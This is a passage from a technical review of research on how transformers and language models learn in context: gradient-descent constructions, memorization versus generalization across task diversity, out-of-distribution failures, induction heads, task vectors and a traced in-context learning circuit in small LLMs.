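The softmax complicates these constructions. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, a single softmax head could not match one gradient step on regression. When attention scores are small, the exponential $e^s$ is close to $1 + s$. The gradient step uses only the $s$ term, and the 1 adds an unwanted contribution from every example. A second head can subtract that contribution. Models with two heads did much better, and their weights nearly cancelled the unwanted contribution, as expected, but they still did somewhat worse than gradient descent.

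The softmax can also be useful in itself. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied classification, which is closer than regression to predicting the next word. Each prompt contained 100 labelled points on a sphere in five dimensions, divided into five classes by their nearest hidden prototype. One softmax layer predicts the class from the scores

$$c_\eta\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{\,c\,x_i^\top x}}{\sum_i e^{\,c\,x_i^\top x}}$$

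where $x$ is the query, $y_i$ marks the class of example $i$, and $c$ and $c_\eta$ are constants. For points on a sphere, the exponential depends only on the distance between $x_i$ and $x$, so nearby examples count more. The researchers showed that this formula is one step of gradient descent in a space of nonlinear features defined by that measure of similarity, known as a kernel. The denominator acts as a learning rate that falls when many examples lie close to the query.

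With its two constants chosen by a search, the formula closely matched a trained layer's predictions and their sensitivity to the query. An adaptive learning rate helped little when the kernel width was badly chosen. A well-chosen width with a fixed learning rate gave nearly the same accuracy as the full softmax layer, but a higher loss because its predictions were less confident. Even on the same task and with one layer, some training runs produced a different algorithm, in which the layer attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their classes.

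Dragutinović and colleagues studied only a single step, so here too a similarity-weighted vote among the examples describes the layer as accurately as kernel gradient descent does. They leave models with several layers and MLPs to future work.

### The evidence for deep softmax models

If a deep transformer fits a linear model to its context by the method of Proposition 2, its later attention layers should hardly need the softmax. A model that worked like a full induction head would rely on it heavily, because finding the closest earlier match requires giving one position nearly all the attention. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this in their standard transformers. For one softmax layer at a time, they trained a linear attention layer to reproduce its outputs and swapped it in. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss. The first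 layer could not be replaced, which fits its role of copying the previous token.

This intervention gives a reason to prefer least squares over nearest-match copying as an explanation for these models. Least squares also suits the task better, because its error hardly depends on the number of dimensions, while the error of copying grows with it. But a layer that works without the softmax does not necessarily perform one iteration of Proposition 2.

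The evidence for that stronger claim is that the error curves matched, both for three layers and three steps and for seven of each. In systems with a partly hidden state and in nonlinear systems, the algorithm matched the transformer only when the researchers gave it suitable features, such as several past observations at once or the true nonlinear transformation. Probes suggested that the transformer's early layers compute similar features. A purpose-built layer that solves the least-squares problem outright performed best overall, and standard models gradually approached its performance as they got deeper.

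A more unusual test used the proposed mechanism to explain a mistake. The researchers gave the trained sequence models ordinary regression problems, which the models had never seen in training, as a list $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$ A model that pairs every token with the next will learn from the correct pairs $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, and also from the meaningless pair $(y_1, x_2)$. Least squares with these false pairs included gets worse at first as examples accumulate, then improves. The transformers showed the same pattern. Their performance improved considerably when the researchers trained a separator token to insert between examples.

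The evidence that deep softmax models run any particular algorithm is mostly correlational. Von Oswald and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues compared outputs and decoded intermediate quantities, but did not report changing such a quantity inside the model to test whether the prediction changed as the algorithm requires. The evidence for gradient descent is far stronger in a single layer of linear attention, where the trained weights almost exactly match the gradient descent construction and a proof shows that the best possible layer has this form.

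## Do these transformers learn a general method or recall their training tasks?

In the regression experiments above, nearly every prompt had new hidden weights, so remembering old ones would not have helped the model. If training instead repeats a limited set of tasks, a transformer can store the tasks in its weights and use the examples in the prompt only to identify which one applies. This works better than a general method on the training tasks, because it needs fewer examples, but it fails on new tasks.

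Small transformers can learn a general method or recall their training tasks, depending on how many tasks they train on, how varied those tasks are, and how long training lasts. Some learn to solve new tasks but lose the ability as training continues. Even those that keep it can fail badly when the numbers in the prompt are much larger than those in training, though it is debatable whether such failures rule out a general method.

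### The best predictor for each purpose

Suppose that training uses $M$ regression tasks with weight vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, and that the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The lowest possible error on these tasks comes from averaging the stored vectors according to how well each fits the examples in the prompt:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

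This is the memorizing predictor. It memorizes tasks rather than prompts, so it still works on new examples of an old task.

If tasks can come from anywhere in a normal distribution with variance 1, the best predictor is ridge regression:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

This is the generalizing predictor, and it contains no information about particular tasks.

For example, suppose there are two training tasks, with slopes 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.1. The prompt contains one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 2.4$. The squared errors of the two slopes are 1.96 and 0.36, so their weights are proportional to $e^{-9.8}$ and $e^{-1.8}$. A slope of 3 is about 3,000 times as likely as a slope of 1, so the memorizing predictor gives a slope of almost exactly 3. Ridge regression gives $2.4/(1 + 0.1) = 2.18$. If the example came from the task with slope 3, the memorizing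 predictor is right after one noisy example. If the true slope is 2.4, ridge regression approaches it as more examples arrive, while the memorizing predictor stays at 3.

### How many tasks it takes

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on different numbers of tasks, up to about a million, and compared each transformer with both predictors. Each problem had eight dimensions, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25.

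With up to about 64 training tasks, the models performed like the memorizing predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The memorizing predictor also gets closer to ridge regression as its stored tasks cover more of the space of possible tasks, but the transformers did so with far fewer tasks. They therefore solved new tasks better than the memorizing predictor, even though training favored that predictor, but had slightly higher error on the training tasks.

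One possible explanation is that these models had not trained long enough to memorize. To check this, the researchers gave the models more prompts per task. Extra training made the models more like the memorizing predictor below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. The threshold roughly doubled whenever the number of dimensions doubled, so it grew more slowly than the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially.

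Alternatively, the models may have stored the tasks imprecisely, which would blur them into something like the full distribution. Raventós and colleagues blurred the memorizing predictor by the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the transformers still outperformed it.

### Generalization that disappears

Below the threshold, a smaller model's predictions first moved towards ridge regression during training and then away from it. The training time at which they were closest to ridge regression grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of tasks.

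*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in image classification. Each prompt contained eight labelled handwritten characters and a ninth to classify. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either copy the label from a matching character in the prompt or memorize each character's label. To tell these apart, the researchers tested the models on prompts with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works.

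Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. Copying was sufficient for every training prompt, so the task did not force the model to abandon it. An earlier study of the same setup stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, and saw no decline, whereas Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. Deeper models also lost the ability. Using more characters slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. A model that passes a test of in-context learning at one point in training may therefore fail it later, even though its training loss has improved.

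Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offered a formula for when these transitions happen. They studied regression, classification, and a task of predicting the next ball drawn from an urn, and treated the model's output as a blend of the two predictors. The share of the memorizing predictor is $1/(1 + e^{-\eta})$, with

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - C$$

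Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is than the generalizing predictor's on the training tasks. $C$ is a penalty for the memorizing predictor's greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing its code and its stored tasks. Early in training, $C$ is larger than the loss term, so the generalizing predictor prevails. The loss term grows with $N$ and eventually exceeds $C$. Adding tasks increases $C$ and reduces $\Delta L$, so the time it takes for generalization to disappear grows faster than the number of tasks.

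The formula's three adjustable constants are $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and one inside $C$. After fitting, the blend explained on average 97% of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions. It also worked for combinations of training time and number of tasks not used for fitting. Networks with wider MLP layers memorized more, and their fitted penalty on complexity was weaker.

This account conflicts with the earlier one about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that models there only get closer to the generalizing predictor as they train, but in the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw models trained on many tasks still drift slowly towards memorization. If that holds generally, the threshold partly depends on how long researchers trained the models.

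The blend also describes only the model's outputs. In the example with slopes 1 and 3, an equal mixture of the two predictors gives a slope of 2.59. A network could produce this slope by running two procedures and averaging their results, or by running a single procedure that gives the same value. Telling which one it uses requires examining the network's internal computations.

### The circuits for recall and for generalization

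Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this question in two-layer transformers. They trained the transformers on data from Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. They varied the number of chains in the training set.

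A model can predict the next state from how often each state has occurred or how often each state has followed each other state. It can use either statistic directly, which works for any chain, or use it to identify a stored chain. The models passed through phases that match each of these four strategies. To find the circuits, the researchers replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the output changed.

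| Strategy | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Generalize from frequencies | The first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and an MLP turns the average into a prediction. |
| Recall from frequencies | The MLPs combine the same average with the current state and retrieve a stored chain's transition probabilities. |
| Generalize from transitions | An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. |
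| Recall from transitions | A "task recognition head" summarizes all the transitions in one vector, which the second MLP uses to retrieve a stored chain's probabilities. |

The task recognition head was new. Its first attention layer looks up the previous state, and the first MLP encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence into a summary, $\varphi$. The second MLP predicts the next state from $\varphi$ and the current state. The encoding has to be nonlinear, because averaging a linear encoding would preserve only how often each state occurs and lose the transitions between states.

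Gibson and colleagues used activation patching to confirm what this vector does. When they inserted $\varphi$ from one chain's sequence while the model processed a sequence from another chain, the model predicted according to the first chain's transition probabilities. Most studies of deep regression models lack this kind of causal evidence.

Two thresholds in the number of chains separate the phases. Below about 94 chains, the models went straight to recall. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to competition between two circuits. Memorizing takes longer with more chains, while an induction head takes about the same time to form regardless, and whichever circuit gets ahead reduces the error that would have trained the other. At 94 chains, some random seeds produced an induction head early and others never did. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled this threshold. Giving the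 second MLP the chain's identity, which makes recall easier to learn, raised the threshold about tenfold.

Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the models generalized first and later switched to recall. The switch came later as the number of chains approached the upper limit, beyond which the researchers expect generalization to be permanent. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and another method gave about 5,000. The researchers attribute the limit to the model's capacity, mainly in the second MLP, which has to produce the right probabilities for every stored chain. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one hidden layer from this MLP cut the limit by a factor of ten. If there is such a limit, Wurgaft and colleagues could be right about slow drift below it and Raventós and colleagues about stable generalization above it.

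A circuit's layout does not always show whether it recalls or generalizes, though. In the simplified model, a task recognition head trained on enough chains also generalized if $\varphi$ had at least about 100 dimensions, one for each possible pair of states. The MLP could then read the transition statistics from $\varphi$ instead of using it to look up a chain.

The circuits also partly overlap, since the induction head and the task recognition head both begin by looking up the previous state. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a similar overlap in their own setup, where in-context learning could not emerge quickly by itself and depended on the slow development of the strategy that later replaced it.

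### The same sequence without circuits

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, questioned whether circuits are needed to explain any of this. They used kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with every training input using a fixed measure of similarity. Training changes only how much each training input counts, so the method can't develop new internal features or an induction head. They treated each regression prompt as one long list of numbers and applied the kernel to that list.

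Kernel methods of this type learn simple polynomials of the input before complicated ones. On the regression task, they first learn to apply the average of the training tasks to the query. With more training data, they add a term proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} x_{\text{query}}$$

which has degree three, because each product multiplies three numbers from the prompt. It is the same sum that one step of gradient descent from zero produces, and it works for any task. Terms of higher degree depend on finer statistics of the training tasks and pull the prediction towards the nearest stored one. The generalizing predictor is therefore approximately the memorizing predictor with its higher-degree terms missing. On this account, a model that generalizes has simply not finished fitting its training data.

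The prediction held for networks with a fixed random hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained. Their error on new tasks was lowest after about a million training prompts and rose again after about ten million.

Turnbull and Simon also reinterpret the effect of task diversity. A normal distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance, and all its higher cumulants (measures of features such as skew and heavy tails) are zero. A random sample of a few tasks has non-zero higher cumulants by chance, and the higher-degree terms use these to memorize. Generalization should therefore depend on how closely the tasks resemble a normal distribution, not on how many there are. With just four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, a random-feature network generalized almost perfectly and showed no sign of memorizing after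 a billion prompts.

They then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers with 256 training tasks in eight dimensions, far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues had found. With ordinary random tasks, adjusted only to have a mean of zero and equal variances, the transformer first generalized and then memorized. When the researchers chose tasks with a smaller fourth cumulant, the transformer memorized later. When they removed the third and fourth cumulants, it kept generalizing until the end of training.

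Generalization followed by memorization is not evidence of two competing circuits, since these results show that it also happens in models that cannot form them. But the results don't show that transformers lack such circuits. Gibson and colleagues identified competing circuits by intervening on trained networks, and shifted the threshold by slowing down one of them. Turnbull and Simon's explanation of why training reaches the generalizing solution first is compatible with a transformer implementing that solution with an induction head.

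The polynomial theory also does not fully describe transformers. With $L$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the degree-three term recovers only a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the generalizing solution, or 64% for 16 examples in eight dimensions. Transformers come much closer to the generalizing solution, so they must learn further terms that help on new tasks. The analysis covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and Turnbull and Simon leave language to future work.

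### Ten times the training range

So far, "new tasks" has meant new samples from the same distribution as the training tasks. A general method such as least squares should work outside that distribution too. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials whose inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1. They then widened the range of the coefficients and kept the range of the inputs the same. The data had no noise, so least squares remained exact however wide the coefficient range.

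The table gives the mean squared error for straight lines, $a + bx$. The last column compares this error with that of always answering zero, which has an expected value of $4r^2/9$ for coefficients between $-r$ and $r$.

| Range of coefficients | Transformer's error | Relative to always answering zero |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 0.002% |
| ±2 | 0.04 | 2% |
| ±3 | 0.62 | 16% |
| ±5 | 4.29 | 39% |
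| ±7 | 10.36 | 48% |
| ±10 | 27.06 | 61% |

The error rises about three-million-fold, whereas larger targets alone would raise it 100-fold. Naim and colleagues call this a cliff, but relative to the size of the targets, performance worsens across the whole range. A simple average of the labels, weighted by each example's closeness to the query, had an error of only 2.75 at the widest range.

The first of the two causes they identify is output saturation. Just before the final readout, a standard transformer normalizes its vector, rescaling it to a fixed typical size. This limits the size of the readout's input, so its output has a maximum and a minimum. A straight line has no such limits, so beyond some point the predictions level off while the true values keep growing.

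If the final normalization were the whole problem, the model might compute the correct answer internally and lose it only at the last step. Removing the normalization from a trained model raised the error to 434 even on ordinary prompts, but this is weak evidence because training had fitted the readout to normalized vectors. A better test was to train a new model without the final normalization. Its error was 0.0000044 within the training range and 35.98 at ten times that range, slightly worse than the original model's. When the researchers multiplied all the labels in a prompt by a constant, both models' predictions grew by less than that factor, whereas least-squares predictions grow by exactly that factor.

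Naim and colleagues conclude that the normalization was not hiding a correct rule. However, their equations imply that the retrained model has another limit. Each attention and MLP layer still normalizes its input, so it can add only a bounded amount to the residual stream. All information about the labels reaches the query's position through these additions, so the prediction cannot keep growing with the labels, with or without the final normalization. The gradient descent construction avoids this limit because it uses linear attention with no normalization, which makes its output proportional to the labels.

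They also tried dividing the labels in each prompt by their scale and multiplying the prediction by that scale afterwards, and report that the general pattern of failure persisted. This is evidence that the failure is not only due to the size of the labels. It is also puzzling, because dividing out the scale should turn a prompt with tenfold coefficients into an ordinary one.

The other proposed cause is attention concentration. A model can't fit a line reliably if it gives very little weight to most of the examples. The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, so if one position's score exceeds all the others by at least $\Delta$, every other position gets at most $e^{-\Delta}$ times its weight. With 40 other positions and a gap of 5, the top position receives at least about 79% of the attention. The gaps grew as the researchers moved the query further outside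 the training range. At nine times the range, attention in the first layer was about as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 1.8 positions.

The evidence that this concentration causes the failure is weaker. Concentration was measured by shifting the query, not the coefficients. Flattening the attention in a trained model did not help, and models trained from scratch with flatter attention, or with linear attention, failed in the same way. Concentration may contribute, but something else must be able to cause the failure on its own.

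### Success outside the training tasks

Some transformers solve tasks of a kind absent from training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used ten-dimensional regression tasks whose weight vectors all had length 1, so each task was a point on a sphere. They trained on tasks within a certain angle of one pole and tested on the rest of the sphere.

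When the training region extended less than about 120 degrees from the pole, the models did well only inside or near it. When it extended further, they did equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. With noisy labels, the transition came at about 135 degrees. The best possible predictor for the training tasks can't do well at the opposite pole, so these models were not just approximating that predictor. The angle of the transition hardly changed with the number of layers or dimensions.

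The extrapolation is less dramatic than it sounds. In ten dimensions, a region extending 120 degrees from the pole covers about 94% of the sphere. And once the region extends past 90 degrees, every missing task is a training task with the signs of all its weights reversed. A model could solve the missing tasks if its predictions changed sign whenever the labels did. Still, the memorizing predictor doesn't have this property, so the models had learned something more general. They also solved tasks with weight vectors shorter than any in training. Goddard and colleagues do not report the same success with longer ones, which fits the results for larger coefficients.

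Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested a more radical change. They trained transformers on 20-dimensional problems but restricted the inputs to ten of the dimensions. On inputs from the other ten, the transformers' error was high, while least squares remained as accurate as before. This test is difficult for any neural network because the unused dimensions were always zero in training, so gradient descent never adjusted the weights applied to them.

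In another version, only the hidden weights were limited to ten dimensions, and the results were very similar. The training inputs still varied in every direction, but the labels never depended on half of those directions, so the best predictor for this data ignores that half. The models may therefore have learned a regression method that assumes only the other ten dimensions matter. Such a method would work for any hidden weights within those dimensions but not for weights outside them.

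### What a failure far from training can show

Naim and colleagues distinguish in-context learning that works on the training distribution from a stronger kind that works for every function in a class and every input. Least squares meets the stronger standard and their transformers do not, which refutes the claim that these models run least squares without restriction. But no transformer with a bounded output could meet that standard on an unlimited range, whatever it computes internally. Failing it therefore does not rule out that a model runs least squares within a limited range, just as we would still say that a pocket calculator adds even if it overflows at nine digits.

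Small errors within the training range raise a similar question. Hill and colleagues found that once the examples determine the answer, least squares is several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformers, even on familiar prompts. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the transformers' squared error stops improving at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. But they also found that transformers struggle to learn precise multiplication, so a model could follow the right steps and still be this inaccurate if each step is slightly off.

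Saying that a model runs a correct algorithm within a limited range is informative only if someone can specify the range and explain why the algorithm fails outside it. The single linear layer described earlier comes closest to this, since it and gradient descent both diverged under the same conditions. For the deeper models, researchers have so far found the limits by testing. Without an independent account of those limits, "least squares within the training range" is hard to distinguish from a flexible approximation fitted only to that range. The successes on the far side of the sphere are evidence for a general method, at least for changes of direction. The failures with larger numbers are compatible with either explanation, because the normalization layers would disrupt both.

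Researchers may at least be able to tell from a model's activations when it has left its range. Hill and colleagues found that final-layer activations varied mainly along the same two directions for familiar prompts, but not for unfamiliar ones. They used this to define a region meant to contain 95% of familiar prompts. For the model trained on half of the input dimensions, 94% of new prompts from the training half fell inside the region, but only 19% of those from the other half did. For a model trained on all 20 dimensions, the figures were 91% and 93%.

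## Do language models learn from examples in the prompt by gradient descent?

The transformers in the last two sections were trained on sequences built for in-context learning. Language models are trained on ordinary text and acquire in-context learning as a by-product. Suppose a prompt contains a dozen sentences, each labeled "foo" if it describes something pleasant and "bar" if it describes something unpleasant. A language model can label the next sentence correctly, even though nothing in its training text gave the two words those meanings.

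In 2022, researchers proposed that language models learn from examples in the prompt through something close to gradient descent on their own weights. Later tests gave the proposal little support. For one simple kind of task, other researchers have since traced how the model gets from the examples to the answer, and they found a different mechanism. The model stores each label with the kind of sentence it followed, then looks up the labels whose sentences match the new one.

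### Prompting as implicit fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a task. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that putting the examples in the prompt has much the same effect.

They started from the fact that gradient descent changes a linear layer by a sum of products. Each example contributes its input $x_i$ multiplied by an error signal $e_i$, which is the gradient at the layer's output times the negative learning rate. For a new input $q$, the changed layer gives

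$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big)q = W_0\,q + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top q)$$

The last term is linear attention, with the old inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues then applied this in reverse. They left out the softmax and split an attention head's output into a part that comes from the query's own tokens and a part that comes from the examples:

$$\Big(W_{\text{no examples}} + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top\Big)q$$

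Here $x'_i$ are the vectors of the example tokens. Attending to the examples has the same effect as adding an update to a weight matrix.

But this algebra holds for every linear attention head, even one with random weights. A head performs gradient descent only if the values $W_V x'_i$ also act as error signals, so that the update reduces some loss. The trained weights showed this in the single-layer regression models, but for language models, Dai and colleagues relied on measurements of similarity.

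The experiments used two GPT-style models and six classification datasets, with up to 32 examples per prompt. For comparison, the key and value matrices of the same models were fine-tuned on the same examples, one example at a time and in the same order.

| Measurement | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 86% | 89% |
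| Cosine similarity between the two changes in attention output (random change: about 0) | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| Similarity of the prompted model's attention within the query to the fine-tuned model's | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| The same, to the original model's | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples (random: 0) | 0.193 | 0.214 |

The first row is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. On one sentiment dataset, prompting raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 92.7%, so it must have corrected at least three-quarters of the model's errors. A large overlap with fine-tuning's corrections was therefore likely whatever the mechanism. Fine-tuning reached only 73.9% on that dataset, far less than prompting did, though the two procedures are supposedly similar. The other similarities are clearly above chance, but most are low on a scale where identical changes would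 score 1.

### Order, outputs and weights

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) tested the proposal in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They distinguish the claim that in-context learning amounts to gradient descent for some transformer weights, which the regression studies support, from the claim that training on ordinary text produces such weights. A critique on the Alignment Forum, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, likewise argues that results from small models trained on toy tasks do not explain models like GPT.

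One of their arguments is that the weight matrices of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, have far fewer entries close to zero than the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would have at that size. Most entries in the construction's weight matrices are zero, and at the size of LLaMA-7B the share would be over 99.99% for the key and query matrices. The difference is weak evidence, because sparsity depends on the coordinates in which a model represents its vectors. Rotating those coordinates would fill the matrices with non-zero entries and leave the computation unchanged.

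A better test is to change the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the gradients, so the order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, and the same was true of two other language models.

However, fine-tuning on one example at a time does depend on the order, and Dai and colleagues fine-tuned this way. Shen and colleagues also tested this kind of fine-tuning, using stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found that prompting was still more sensitive to order. But they fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples and measured every 20 passes, whereas Dai and colleagues used a single pass. Sensitivity to order fell as fine-tuning continued, so the comparison probably overstates the difference.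 Gradient descent inside the activations can also depend on order, as in the linear models trained on sequences, where each position had access only to earlier ones.

Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. On the news task, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%, roughly what prompting achieved with a handful. Fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, where a smaller internal model might plausibly be, left similar gaps, though the researchers could not test every subset of the weights.

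### Untrained models as a baseline

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reports the result most damaging to the original measurements. It repeats the comparison on models with random weights, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt. Averaged over five datasets, the similarity between changes in attention output was 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model, and 0.12 for a model that kept only its trained embeddings and normalization layers. This similarity therefore does not come from an algorithm that the model learned. On a corrected measure of changes in attention patterns, however, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one, at 0.22 against 0.15.

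These scores are lower than the original ones because Deutch and colleagues also fixed a flaw in the metric. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output vector to length 1 before computing the changes. Suppose that the unprompted output is $z$, and that prompting and fine-tuning add two random vectors $r$ and $r'$. Both are $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$ and at right angles to it and to each other. After rescaling, the two changes are

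$$\frac{r - z}{2\|z\|} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{r' - z}{2\|z\|}$$

Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 1/4, even though the changes are unrelated. This is higher than either similarity reported in 2022.

Deutch and colleagues also note that information flows differently in learning from a prompt and in fine-tuning. As the model processes a prompt, each layer can use only the outputs of earlier layers. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer passes back through all the later ones, so the layer's update depends on computations that have not yet happened when the prompt reaches that layer.

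They designed a layer-by-layer form of gradient descent to see whether a more plausible version would fit better. This method converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, then uses the prediction's error to update only that layer. Average similarity to prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs, and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention patterns. Both scores are still low, and the new method also made much larger updates, which may account for some of the improvement.

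These objections apply to gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. In the regression studies, gradient descent instead meant fitting a small linear model whose weights exist only in the transformer's activations. This procedure needs no information from later layers. A language model could still use such a procedure, but the 2022 similarity scores are not evidence that it does.

### Induction heads

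Other researchers started with the model's components rather than a candidate algorithm. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, in the broad sense of predicting later tokens better than earlier ones.

In models with at least two layers, this improvement appeared abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The gain between the 50th and 500th tokens rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, and then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same period. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

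Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They built the previous-token step, which normally takes a separate layer, into the keys:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models also improved at in-context learning, which they had hardly done before, and models with more layers improved earlier in training. This is good evidence that induction heads are enough to produce the abrupt improvement. It doesn't show that large models still depend mainly on them at the end of training.

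Those results concern prediction in general. For tasks defined by a few examples, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) used ablation to separate the effects of induction heads from those of function-vector heads, which sit slightly deeper in the model, and found that accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads.

Induction-like attention can appear even when training does not directly reward copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that ignores the loss on tokens an induction head could predict. With this method, the abrupt transition disappeared, but some heads still attended to the token after an earlier match, though more weakly. Finding such heads is therefore weak evidence about how a model learns a particular task.

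### Task vectors and function vectors

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model answers "Yellow". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested whether the model first compresses the examples into a single vector and then applies that vector to the query. Mittal and colleagues use the same split, into $g$ and $f$, to describe learned algorithms in general.

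"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" (Hendel et al., 2023) ran the model on the examples followed by an unrelated query, such as "Plum →", and saved the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer. It then ran the model on "Corn →" without any examples and inserted the saved vector at the same layer. Across 18 tasks and several models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the model kept about 80–90% of the accuracy it had when prompted with examples. With neither the examples nor the vector, its accuracy was only 10–20%.

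In a further test, the inserted vector came from a different task than the one shown by the examples in the prompt. When the examples showed how to name the next letter and the vector came from capitalization, the model correctly capitalized the letter 77% of the time. The later layers evidently rely mostly on the vector, even when the examples remain visible.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a related intervention that uses the outputs of individual attention heads. The researchers averaged each head's output over prompts for one task and measured how much inserting that average helped restore the correct answer. A small set of heads had the largest effects on many tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is called a function vector. Adding it to the activations on another prompt can make the model perform that task.

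A vector that triggers translation may only identify a task that the model already knew. It would then resemble the task recognition head that Gibson and colleagues found in small transformers, whose summary vector retrieves a stored task. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the model builds the vector or how later layers use it. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that a single vector was enough for a task that draws on stored knowledge but not for a categorization task. With arbitrary labels, the model has to track which label goes with which category, and it seems to keep that information at the label words.

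### From the examples to the answer

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three language models learn from examples in the prompt. The models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, have 3 to 4 billion parameters and had not undergone instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Each line of a prompt contained a short sentence, an arrow and a label, except the last, which stopped at the arrow. The main tests used two classes and at most twelve examples.

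They used pairs of prompts that differed in only one place, such as a single sentence or label. By copying activations from one prompt to the other, they could measure how much of the difference in the answer each activation carried. Their measure, the margin, is how far the correct label's log-probability exceeds the wrong label's. A margin of 2 nats means the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

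In this example, the prompt with pleasant sentences labeled "foo" and unpleasant ones labeled "bar" ends with a new complaint. The steps below are for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers.

The model stores the examples using about twenty "writer" heads in layers 10 to 23. These heads attend from each label back to the sentence before it and add the sentence's class to the residual stream at the label's position. That position then holds both the class and the label, for instance "unpleasant" and "bar". Later attention heads use the class as a key and the label as a value.

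To confirm this, the researchers patched the keys and values separately in eight of the heads that read the slots. The table shows the change in the margin in nats, with negative numbers indicating a shift towards the other label.

| Change to the prompt | Patching keys | Patching values |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

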